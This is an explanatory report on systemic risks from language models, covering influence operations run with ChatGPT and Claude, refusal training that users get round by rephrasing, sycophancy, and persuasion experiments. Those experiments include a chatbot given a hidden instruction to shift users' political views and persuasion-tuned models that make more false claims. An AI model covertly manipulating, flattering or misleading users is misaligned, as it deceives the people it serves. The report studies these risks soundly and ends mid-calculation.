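# Systemic risks of large language models: misinformation, harmful uses and how organisations can anticipate misuse

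## What makes a risk from language models systemic?

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. It answers a question piece by piece, and each piece is a likely continuation of the text so far. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products built on such models. People use them to look things up, write letters and computer code, and increasingly to carry out errands online. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports that ChatGPT alone has more than a billion users a week.

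Because language models have so many users, a fault too rare for any one person to notice can still affect a whole society, and so can an abuse that only a tiny share of users attempt. Researchers and lawmakers call risks on this scale "systemic", but they disagree on what the word covers.

### How the models work and who can reach them

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes how developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples. Each time the model predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. This takes weeks or months on tens, sometimes hundreds, of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but has not been trained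 to behave in a particular way, so it will continue a threatening letter as readily as a recipe.

In post-training, the developer shapes how the model behaves by training it further on examples of good answers. People then rate its outputs, and the developer uses the ratings as a reward to make answers like the ones they preferred more likely. Where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics, correctness can be the reward instead. Developers also train the model at this stage to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Refusal training changes what the model tends to do but may leave the underlying information in place, which is one reason users can sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. Ratings are also an imperfect measure of truth. People like agreement, and Bengio and colleagues note that models trained on human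 feedback sometimes pander to the user, which researchers call sycophancy.

A chatbot is a model plus other software. Many chatbots search the web before answering and give the model the text they find. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. It lets a model handle events more recent than its training data, but the answer can only be as good as the pages the search finds. In an agent, software connects the model to tools such as a browser, a memory and a file system, and lets it take many steps towards a goal with little supervision. An agent can therefore buy something or delete a file by mistake, whereas a chatbot's mistake usually has consequences only if a person acts on it.

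The company that trains a model (the developer) is often not the company that offers it to the public (the deployer). For example, a bank that builds its customer-service assistant on another firm's model is the deployer.

The risk of misuse depends heavily on how people access a model. Most of the strongest models run on the developer's own computers, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can filter those requests, monitor accounts for abuse, close them, and fix a weakness for everyone at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. This greatly benefits researchers and small firms, who can adapt a model that would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build and keep sensitive data on their own machines. But anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer can neither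 see this happen nor recall the copies. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year, so a closed model's safeguards may prevent a particular misuse only until open-weight models catch up.

### Two meanings of "systemic"

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. Misuse is deliberate and includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions are unintended failures, from invented facts to systems that escape human control. Systemic risks come from widespread deployment across society and the economy. They examine two examples, the effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and decide for themselves. They add that the groups are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Misinformation can fall into more than one group,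 since a false answer read by one person is a malfunction but becomes closer to a systemic problem if a tenth of the electorate reads it.

The EU AI Act's *Article 3*, point 65, instead defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable damage to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the developer through the companies that build on the model to the people who use their products.

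The two definitions are nearly opposite. In the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report*, systemic risks arise from changes in behaviour, organisations and social structures, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". The European definition starts from capabilities. If a frontier model helps someone build a biological weapon, the case fits the Act's wording well, but the international report classifies it as misuse. If an older, weaker model slowly erodes the reading skills of a generation of schoolchildren, the risk is systemic under the report but not on a plain reading of the Act, because the harm is not specific to the most advanced models. Developers' legal duties depend on the European wording, which is imprecise. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act builds uncertainty into the law by making systemic risk a flexible category without settling what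 belongs in it.

In this report, a systemic risk is a risk of harm to society as a whole. The harm may come from many separate abuses or from ordinary use, and the cause may be how capable a model is or how many people rely on it. Harms to privacy can also reach that scale, but they raise separate questions, and this report does not cover them.

### Why scale matters

A language model that rarely misleads can still produce many misleading answers if enough people use it. Suppose a billion people each ask a model ten factual questions a week, and one answer in a thousand is misleading. The model would give ten million misleading answers a week, but each user would get one only about every two years. Few human advisers could match that record, so users would have no particular reason to complain or even notice. If the developer cut the error rate tenfold, the model would still give a million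 misleading answers every week.

The number of users in this example is realistic. By November 2026 ChatGPT had reached 1.2 billion weekly users and handled about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of figures from Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product. The error rate is much harder to estimate because it varies with the model, the question and what counts as misleading.

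Errors from one source also tend to repeat. If a model has the wrong voter registration deadline for one region, many voters there may get the same wrong date, whereas their wrong answers would vary if each asked a different acquaintance. Deliberate abuse also grows with the number of users. If one user in a hundred thousand wanted to run a scam, a billion users would include ten thousand would-be scammers.

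This arithmetic does not measure harm, though. Most misleading answers concern things nobody acts on, and some users check the answers they get. More importantly, the same people would otherwise have used a search engine or asked a relative, and some of them would still have been misinformed. An estimate of the harm from language models has to subtract the harm that would have happened without them.

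### Marginal risk and uplift

That subtraction has a name. Marginal risk is the harm to expect with a model available, minus the harm to expect from the tools people already had:

*marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it*

The baseline includes search engines, textbooks, hired writers and any models already in circulation. Uplift is a narrower idea that refers to how much a model increases the speed, scale or depth of what a person or group can do. Researchers can measure it by giving a task to two groups, one with the model and one with, say, ordinary internet access, and comparing the results. Such a study measures the model's effect on the task, but it doesn't establish whether difficulty with that task was what kept an ill-intentioned person from causing harm.

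A hypothetical covert propaganda group has five writers who together produce 200 social media posts a day. The group adopts a language model and now produces 20,000 posts a day, in better English. A test of the model would correctly find that it can write propaganda, and an uplift study would find a hundredfold gain in output. But if the group's accounts have few real followers, and the platform shows their posts to the same 3,000 people as before, most of whom already agreed, the public is hardly worse off. The group's obstacle was finding an audience, and the model didn't help with that. Bengio and colleagues similarly report that some theoretical work and simulations suggest the cost of distribution and the difficulty of persuading people will limit the impact of manipulation in general.

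The outcome in this example could easily be different. If the group had an audience in a country whose language none of its writers spoke, and that was all that held it back, a model that made translation modestly easier would lead to real harm. Cheap writing might also attract new groups that could never have paid five people. Knowing that a model can do a task is therefore of little use without knowing which step limited the group and whether the model makes that step easier.

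Marginal risk can be a poor guide to decisions because its baseline moves. Each new model is compared with the last one, so it seems to add little risk. If ten successive releases each raise the expected harm by five per cent, each may pass as a small addition, yet together they raise it by 63 per cent. Bengio and colleagues warn of this build-up in their discussion of open-weight models, where a release cannot be undone. A developer can guard against it by also comparing each new model with a fixed earlier baseline.

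### What 272 experts expected

One widely used catalogue lists 1,725 candidate risks, collected from 74 earlier lists. Much less work has gone into ranking them. The largest recent attempt is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey that used the Delphi method. In this method, experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and may then revise their answers. The 272 participants came from 37 countries and went through up to three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 completed all three.

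The survey covered 24 risks from AI of all kinds, language models included. For each risk in their own field, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to what they expected over the next five years. "Substantial", the middle level, meant for instance 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or something as bad in another domain, such as a global breakdown of truth and trust. If companies and governments carried on as they were, these five risks came out as the most severe:

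| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

False information is a surprising inclusion among these risks, especially because the label covers only falsehoods that AI systems produce or spread inadvertently. Deliberate disinformation was a separate item. In a second scenario, where companies and governments took pragmatic and cost-effective precautions, the experts expected less harm from all 24 risks, and their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from false information fell to between 5 and 10 per cent.

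These numbers deserve considerable caution because they are averages of subjective estimates, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on the wording of the scale. They note that the examples at a given level may not be equally bad. Permanent authoritarian rule over the world counts as "catastrophic" alongside a million deaths, though it might belong with a hundred million. After a pilot, they also raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some existing risks already did more than $10 billion of damage a year. This left losses between the two figures without a level. Small changes of this kind could move a risk across the 10 per cent line. At the lower end of the scale, any technology with a billion users could easily cause $100 million of damage worldwide over five years, so a mean a little above "substantial" is less alarming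 than it sounds.

The panel consisted of AI risk specialists with no known track record as forecasters. Earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. People who volunteer for such a survey may also worry more than their colleagues, and only 71 of the 272 claimed expertise in false information. When the whole panel picked its top three concerns from the full list, false information dropped out of the top five, while deliberate disinformation came third, chosen by 22 per cent. Neither question covered marginal risk. The experts estimated the harm from AI without subtracting the harm that older sources of falsehood would have caused anyway.

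The experts surveyed also rated users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but gave the affected public only minimal to moderate responsibility for dealing with them. They placed the main responsibility on developers of general-purpose models and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues see a moral hazard in this split, because a developer that slows down to make its model safer bears the losses from the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Aviation and medicine have the same split between firms and their passengers or patients, and mandatory standards and liability give those firms reasons to take care. Further data could correct the experts' view of who is exposed, but it can't settle who is responsible, because that depends partly on a judgement about fairness.

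## How do influence operations use language models, and whom do they reach?

Deliberate disinformation came third among the surveyed experts' top concerns. Its organised form is the influence operation, an attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Governments run these operations against foreign electorates, political groups run them at home, and marketing firms sell them to clients. Influence operations are older than language models. In 2016, for example, staff of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, posed as Americans on social media.

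Much of the public evidence on how influence operations use language models comes from the developers OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish reports on accounts they have banned. These reports are unusually detailed because operators type their plans and drafts into the model, whereas a social media company usually sees an operation only once its posts are circulating.

### What a model does at each stage

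An operation begins by choosing whom to influence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a commercial platform for manipulating Malaysian elections, which its operators built with Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic links the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to it. The operators loaded census data and millions of voter records, then profiled all 222 parliamentary constituencies for tensions over race, religion and royalty. Other requests at this stage resemble ordinary web searches. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* mentions operators who asked ChatGPT for niche forums and for lists of common Tibetan names.

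The operation also needs personas, invented people who appear to hold its opinions. A model can supply a name, a biography and a consistent way of writing. A group that Anthropic links to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition movement, impersonated a real activist instead. It had Claude read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts and told it to write as him. It then used Claude to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't realise they weren't talking to him.

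Writing is the most familiar use, and it mainly gives operators volume and fluency. A French advertising agency, LKM Company, used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. The agency sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. An operator in Kenya requested tweets in batches of exactly 50, written to look like spontaneous grassroots comments. That operator had already decided on the political message and used the same routine to advertise retail brands. Some operators also try to hide their use of a model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes two operations that removed the long dashes from ChatGPT's text, in one case leaving a garbled article on a Ghanaian news site.

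Posting at scale depends more on software than on prose, and operators use models to write that software too. The Malaysian platform controlled about 1,000 fake accounts on X, formerly Twitter. Its code made each account look like an ordinary user's for a while before putting it to political use, and regularly changed the account's internet address to evade detection. Operators often use the same accounts for amplification, which makes a post look popular. In an operation about the arrest in Argentina of an alleged Russian cult leader, operators used some ChatGPT accounts to generate articles and others to generate comments on them, so most of the apparent debate came from the operation itself.

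Finally, whoever pays for an influence operation wants to see results. Russian operatives working in Latin America used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operatives wanted a shortcut and that taking it helped get them caught.

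One person can now run most of these stages. An operator in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce false news in Bengali that favoured the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024. A program named "fake_news_3.py" requested 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts at a time, and produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories in total. The operator turned the output into audio and video, and a second script scheduled the videos on YouTube well in advance. The intended viewers were rural party supporters with limited literacy. Anthropic found no evidence that the party directed or paid for the work.

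Anthropic says that several of its cases would otherwise have required a whole team. That is plausible, but it is an investigator's judgement, since nobody has compared the same groups working with and without a model. OpenAI made a more modest claim about two operations it exposed in October 2026. It found that they "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026).

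### The Breakout Scale

Cheaper production matters only if the results reach someone. Both companies rate reach on a scale from Ben Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020). Nimmo devised it while at Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, and later became an investigator at OpenAI. Outsiders rarely know what an operation was meant to achieve or whether it changed anyone's mind, so Nimmo based the scale on what they can observe, which is how many platforms and communities the material reaches and who picks it up.

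| Category | How far the operation spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Chinese tariff campaign |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | Malaysian election platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Bangladeshi fake news |
| Four | Into mainstream media | Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic |
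| Five | Repetition by politicians, celebrities or other prominent people | Russian operation in Latin America |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None of the cases in this section |

A higher category does not necessarily mean a larger audience. OpenAI put the operation about the alleged cult leader at the low end of Category Four because some Argentinian news sites had carried its articles, although its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. It put a content farm linked to the Russian network Rybar in Category Three because no mainstream outlet had repeated the material, even though Rybar's main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers. The boundaries between categories are also imprecise. Anthropic rated the Bangladeshi operation a category above the Malaysian one because matching videos had appeared on several channels, yet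 it found no sign of an audience beyond those channels.

Some operations aim for only a small audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that try to go viral and fits others poorly. For example, an operation that Anthropic links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates ghost-wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council and compiled dossiers on UN investigators who had criticised the country's conduct in Sudan. Reaching a few dozen diplomats would have been enough. Harassment campaigns need to reach only their victims, and a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described dissidents who posted less, or stopped altogether, after sustained abuse. OpenAI could not verify all of the user's claims but warned against taking them lightly.

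### Which operations found an audience

Operations that tried to build an audience through fake accounts mostly failed. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two campaigns by ChatGPT users who were probably in China. In the data-centre campaign, operators posed as ordinary Americans, complained that AI was raising household electricity bills, and linked to genuine news stories. In the tariff campaign, they asked ChatGPT for comments and cartoons attacking US trade policy, telling it to depict President Trump but never Xi Jinping. OpenAI rated the tariff campaign Category One, the lowest level on its impact scale, and found no meaningful breakout from the data-centre campaign. Many Americans already worried about electricity prices, so a few extra posts were unlikely to change the debate.

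A more elaborate attempt, the International Burke Institute, did slightly better. It posed as a community of experts based in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that the campaign had used ChatGPT mostly to write promotional posts. To appear authoritative, the institute relied on the older methods of copying articles and misusing experts' names. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, and the site credited one on migration policy to an Australian professor of food science. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the site listed at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of it. Most of the posts drew few views, but related Telegram channels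 generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category Three.

By contrast, operations reached more people when they used outlets that already had an audience. Anthropic banned four accounts whose users prepared material for Russian state media, including Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, turned local news into Russian-language articles and amplified fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the 2025 parliamentary election. Several outlets repeated the same stories and so seemed to confirm one another. Another user wrote captions and voice-over scripts for live television, at least some of which aired. Anthropic did not assign these operations a Breakout category. The material it could match to published items ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to broadcast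 copy, and it could not tell how much of the outlets' output involved Claude. The broadcasters would have had their viewers without Claude, so its contribution was to let one employee produce more.

The Latin American operation, which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls "Dark Clark", spread the most widely. The operatives said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, a Polish outlet picked it up, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning the entry of people who professed support for Bandera. The operation did not need a large network of convincing chatbots to spread this far. According to Bot Mutiny's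 *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated it Category Five, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. One could argue for Six, since a school that holds an event because of a forged email has taken concrete action.

The Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed alongside it is better evidence that a model can matter. Its operators used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Their bulk-generated social media comments drew little attention. Linvill told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut here, because it made the articles' language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar operation would have struggled to do a few years earlier. The model may well have overcome the operators' lack of fluent English.

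OpenAI's February report contains two measurements of how much distribution matters. A user linked to Rybar generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and investigators found that different accounts had posted six of them. The most-seen tweet got over 150,000 views, from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least-seen got 57, from an account with 827. This is close to a natural experiment, but it is tiny and the wording of the tweets varied. Follower counts may not explain the whole difference either, because the ratio between the two view counts was over three times the ratio between the follower counts. The second measurement comes from the user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who recorded that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or about 0.3 per cent, got over 300 shares or comments. Nimmo had already called distribution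 the main challenge in 2024, in remarks published by LAist, and the later cases mostly support this.

### Could AI personas fake public agreement?

The failures of past influence operations may be a poor guide to future ones. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that groups of AI agents could overcome the limits that held earlier operations back. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people respond, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms.

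The danger they stress most is false consensus. People treat the number of others who hold a view as evidence for it, which is sensible when those others made up their minds independently, because their individual errors tend to cancel out. But if one operator controls fifty voices in a discussion, they provide only as much evidence as one, and a reader who counts fifty will be far too confident. Older networks of automated accounts tried this, but they repeated themselves, and platforms catch such networks by looking for suspiciously similar behaviour. A language model can give every persona its own vocabulary, interests and posting hours. It can also place personas in opposing political communities, so that a claim appears to have support from both sides.

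Schroeder and colleagues call these harms conditional. They acknowledge that Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content. They attribute these limits partly to the cost and slowness of human labour. A swarm could test millions of small variations and keep the ones that worked.

Parts of such a swarm already exist. The operation linked to the People's Mojahedin used a shared AI agent with long-term memory, which kept producing content without a person directing each session, although a committee still approved the output. The Malaysian platform had the accounts a swarm would need. But none of the cases here, as the companies describe them, combines all five features, and Schroeder and colleagues do not present a measured example of a complete swarm. LKM's network was still detectable in the old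 way, because on one day in September 2025 its sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

AI personas could plausibly create a false impression of consensus, but the cases suggest that convincing personas are not enough. People have to see the accounts to be misled by them, and new accounts with no followers mostly interact with each other. A swarm of personas might overcome this by joining ordinary conversations for months until real people followed it. Or it might target a small forum, where twenty personas could outnumber the regular members. The forum operation would rate only Category One on the Breakout Scale, however badly it misled the people there. The main open question is therefore whether long-lived AI personas can win real followers and replies, and platforms hold most of the data that could answer it. Whether apparent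 agreement then changes anyone's mind is a separate question, which experiments on persuasion address more directly.

### What company reports miss

Readers cannot tell from either company's reports how common influence operations are. Anthropic describes its cases as the "most notable and novel" it has found, says they are not typical misuse, and gives no total from which to calculate a rate. Selection also distorts the picture of operators' skill in both directions. Companies prefer to publish striking cases, which makes operators look more sophisticated than they usually are, but they can only publish cases they detect and may miss the most careful operators.

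The finding that most operations reach few people has a similar weakness. Anthropic says it disrupted LKM's network before it could build an authentic audience, so the low rating partly reflects the ban. Once material leaves the model, the developer has to search for it on other companies' platforms, and it will miss posts that someone edited or that a platform has already deleted. To fill these gaps, investigators often depend on what operators tell their bosses, and operators are unlikely to report that a campaign failed. NPR reports that the Russian operatives in Latin America took credit for events they had not caused. The Malaysian platform's dashboard showed millions of views and likes for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify those figures.

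The companies also want to show that their safeguards work, and they choose which cases to publish. This conflict of interest is strongest in OpenAI's June report, for which the company investigated campaigns against data centres and against itself. OpenAI needs more data centres, so it has a reason to publicise foreign involvement in the opposition to them. Its evidence of hidden Chinese operators may be sound, and it does describe the underlying debate as legitimate, but independent confirmation would be especially valuable.

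Operators use models from several developers, but each developer sees only the use of its own. One Russia-linked user asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. Developers can partly make up for this by sharing leads, as OpenAI did when it alerted Anthropic to the Kenyan operator.

That does not help when an operator runs an open-weight model on its own computers, where the developer cannot monitor it. In October 2025 the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Other reports from this user described local use of the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. The campaign seems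 to have failed, with single-digit views for its YouTube videos. But OpenAI could trace it only because the user came back to have the report edited, and either of those local models could have edited it instead.

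## Can language models change what people believe and do?

On 14 May 2025 a baseball podcast's account asked Grok, the chatbot on X, for a player's statistics. Grok supplied them, then added a monologue about attacks on white farmers in South Africa, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a similar answer to a question about another player's salary. The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted. Elon Musk's company xAI, which owns Grok, blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. xAI said the change bypassed its usual review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

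The episode showed that a single edit can insert a political message into a chatbot's answers on unrelated subjects, though it is not evidence that Grok changed anyone's mind. The owner of a popular chatbot already has an audience, which covert influence operations have to find first. This edit was so clumsy that users noticed it almost immediately, but a subtler one might go unnoticed for months. How much harm such an edit could do depends on how persuasive models are and how often they have a chance to persuade people.

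### How researchers measure persuasion

Most experiments follow the same plan. Researchers ask people how far they agree with a statement, then randomly assign some of them to chat with a model instructed to change their minds. The others chat about something neutral or watch an unrelated video. Everyone then answers the question again, and the difference between the groups is the effect.

Researchers often report effects in percentage points, which can mean two things. If people rate their agreement from 0 to 100, an effect of 10 points means the average rating moved by 10. A few people may have moved a long way, or many people slightly. If the outcome is yes or no, such as whether someone signs a petition, an effect of 10 points means ten more people in every hundred signed.

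Other results are reported in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread and let readers compare studies that used different scales. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 64 per cent of it, while an effect of 0.034 would move them above only 51 per cent.

### What makes a model persuasive

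Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Chatting with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions 41 per cent more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model, and 36 to 42 per cent of the chat's effect remained a month later.

Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51 per cent in relative terms, and better instructions raised it by up to 27 per cent. The training method that worked best used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted effect. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence moved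 people by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible.

Giving the model information about the listener so that it could personalise what it said, a practice many people fear, added only about 0.4 points. Larger models were more persuasive, but using ten times as much computing power to train them added only about 1.6 points.

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as one version of the much larger GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems outside any developer's safeguards. This worry is reasonable, but developing their method took tens of thousands of conversations, with the change of opinion measured for each, and a reward model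 that was itself a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's service.

### Why more persuasive models are less accurate

Models were more persuasive when told to use facts than when told to tell stories or appeal to the listener's values, and conversations with more checkable claims were generally more persuasive. The researchers had a model with web search rate 466,769 of the claims, and it rated 81 per cent as accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

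The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30 per cent were inaccurate. The averages across all set-ups were 5.6 claims and 16 per cent. This works out to six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation in the most persuasive set-ups, compared with about one on average.

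The false claims themselves do not seem to explain why the models persuade people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. One plausible explanation for the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is that a model that has to keep producing supporting facts runs out of good ones. The trade-off may also be avoidable, since training Llama models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate without making them less persuasive.

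Listeners are unlikely to keep persuaders accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether the listener felt lied to.

### Models against expert humans

In April 2026, the review *Lies, damned lies, and language statistics* (2026) rated models as roughly as persuasive as untrained people. Two months later, Hackenburg and colleagues published their comparison of models with experts, which covers 18,978 text conversations. They did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or a model. The human debaters chose the issues, received about eight hours' pay for research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later received coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written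 at any point in their past conversations.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models' advantage came mainly from the amount they could write. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. The models' lead might well be smaller in speech, where a listener cannot take in several hundred words at once, or against a friend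 the listener already trusts.

Most of the effect had also faded five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. A single conversation in January would probably have little influence on a November vote, but one in the last week of a campaign could have much more.

### From opinions to actions

People who change their opinion may not change their behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, with 14,779 UK adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. A persuasive conversation with AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first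 experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The researchers found no significant correlation between the two effects across 15 combinations of model and conversation type or across eight strategies, but with so few comparisons they could easily have missed a moderate one. The results for the fact-heavy strategy are more convincing evidence. It was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of the eight at winning signatures, adding 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for a strategy of getting people to plan how they would act.

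Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. A model may therefore help a group get its sympathisers to act even if it changes nobody's opinion, and a misuse assessment that measures only opinions would miss this risk.

Models can also persuade people to donate small sums of money. In the comparison with experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude by 21 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Signing a petition or giving a few pence is much easier than changing one's vote, so these results may not extend to harder decisions.

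### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

In all the experiments so far, researchers paid people to have the persuasive conversation. A chatbot owner who wanted to influence users secretly would have to wait for a suitable subject to come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler version of the Grok episode in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

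Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks as an ordinary assistant, with web search and voice, and could import their preferences from another chatbot. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks. One group of 1,422 people used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. A control group of 1,106 used the ordinary version. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary version, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

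The hidden instruction told the chatbot to add only one or two sentences about basic income, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation already touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it fits into many everyday conversations and few Americans hold firm views on it. They also paid participants $4 for every week with at least ten conversations, which gave the chatbot more opportunities to mention basic income than it would normally have.

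Even so, only a third of the first group had encountered the subject after five weeks. The researchers then added economic news and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60 per cent by the end. Overall, the chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

The hidden instruction shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction (0.05 points on a five-point agreement scale), while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 (0.49 points). In a ballot on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden instruction would have changed the vote by an estimated 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The uncertainty range for the 1-point estimate is −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero.

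### Why passing mentions did so little

Low exposure is only part of the explanation. Suppose that everyone who encountered the subject had moved as much as people did after an open conversation, while the other 40 per cent did not move at all. The average effect would have been:

*0.60 × 0.36 = 0.216 standard deviations*

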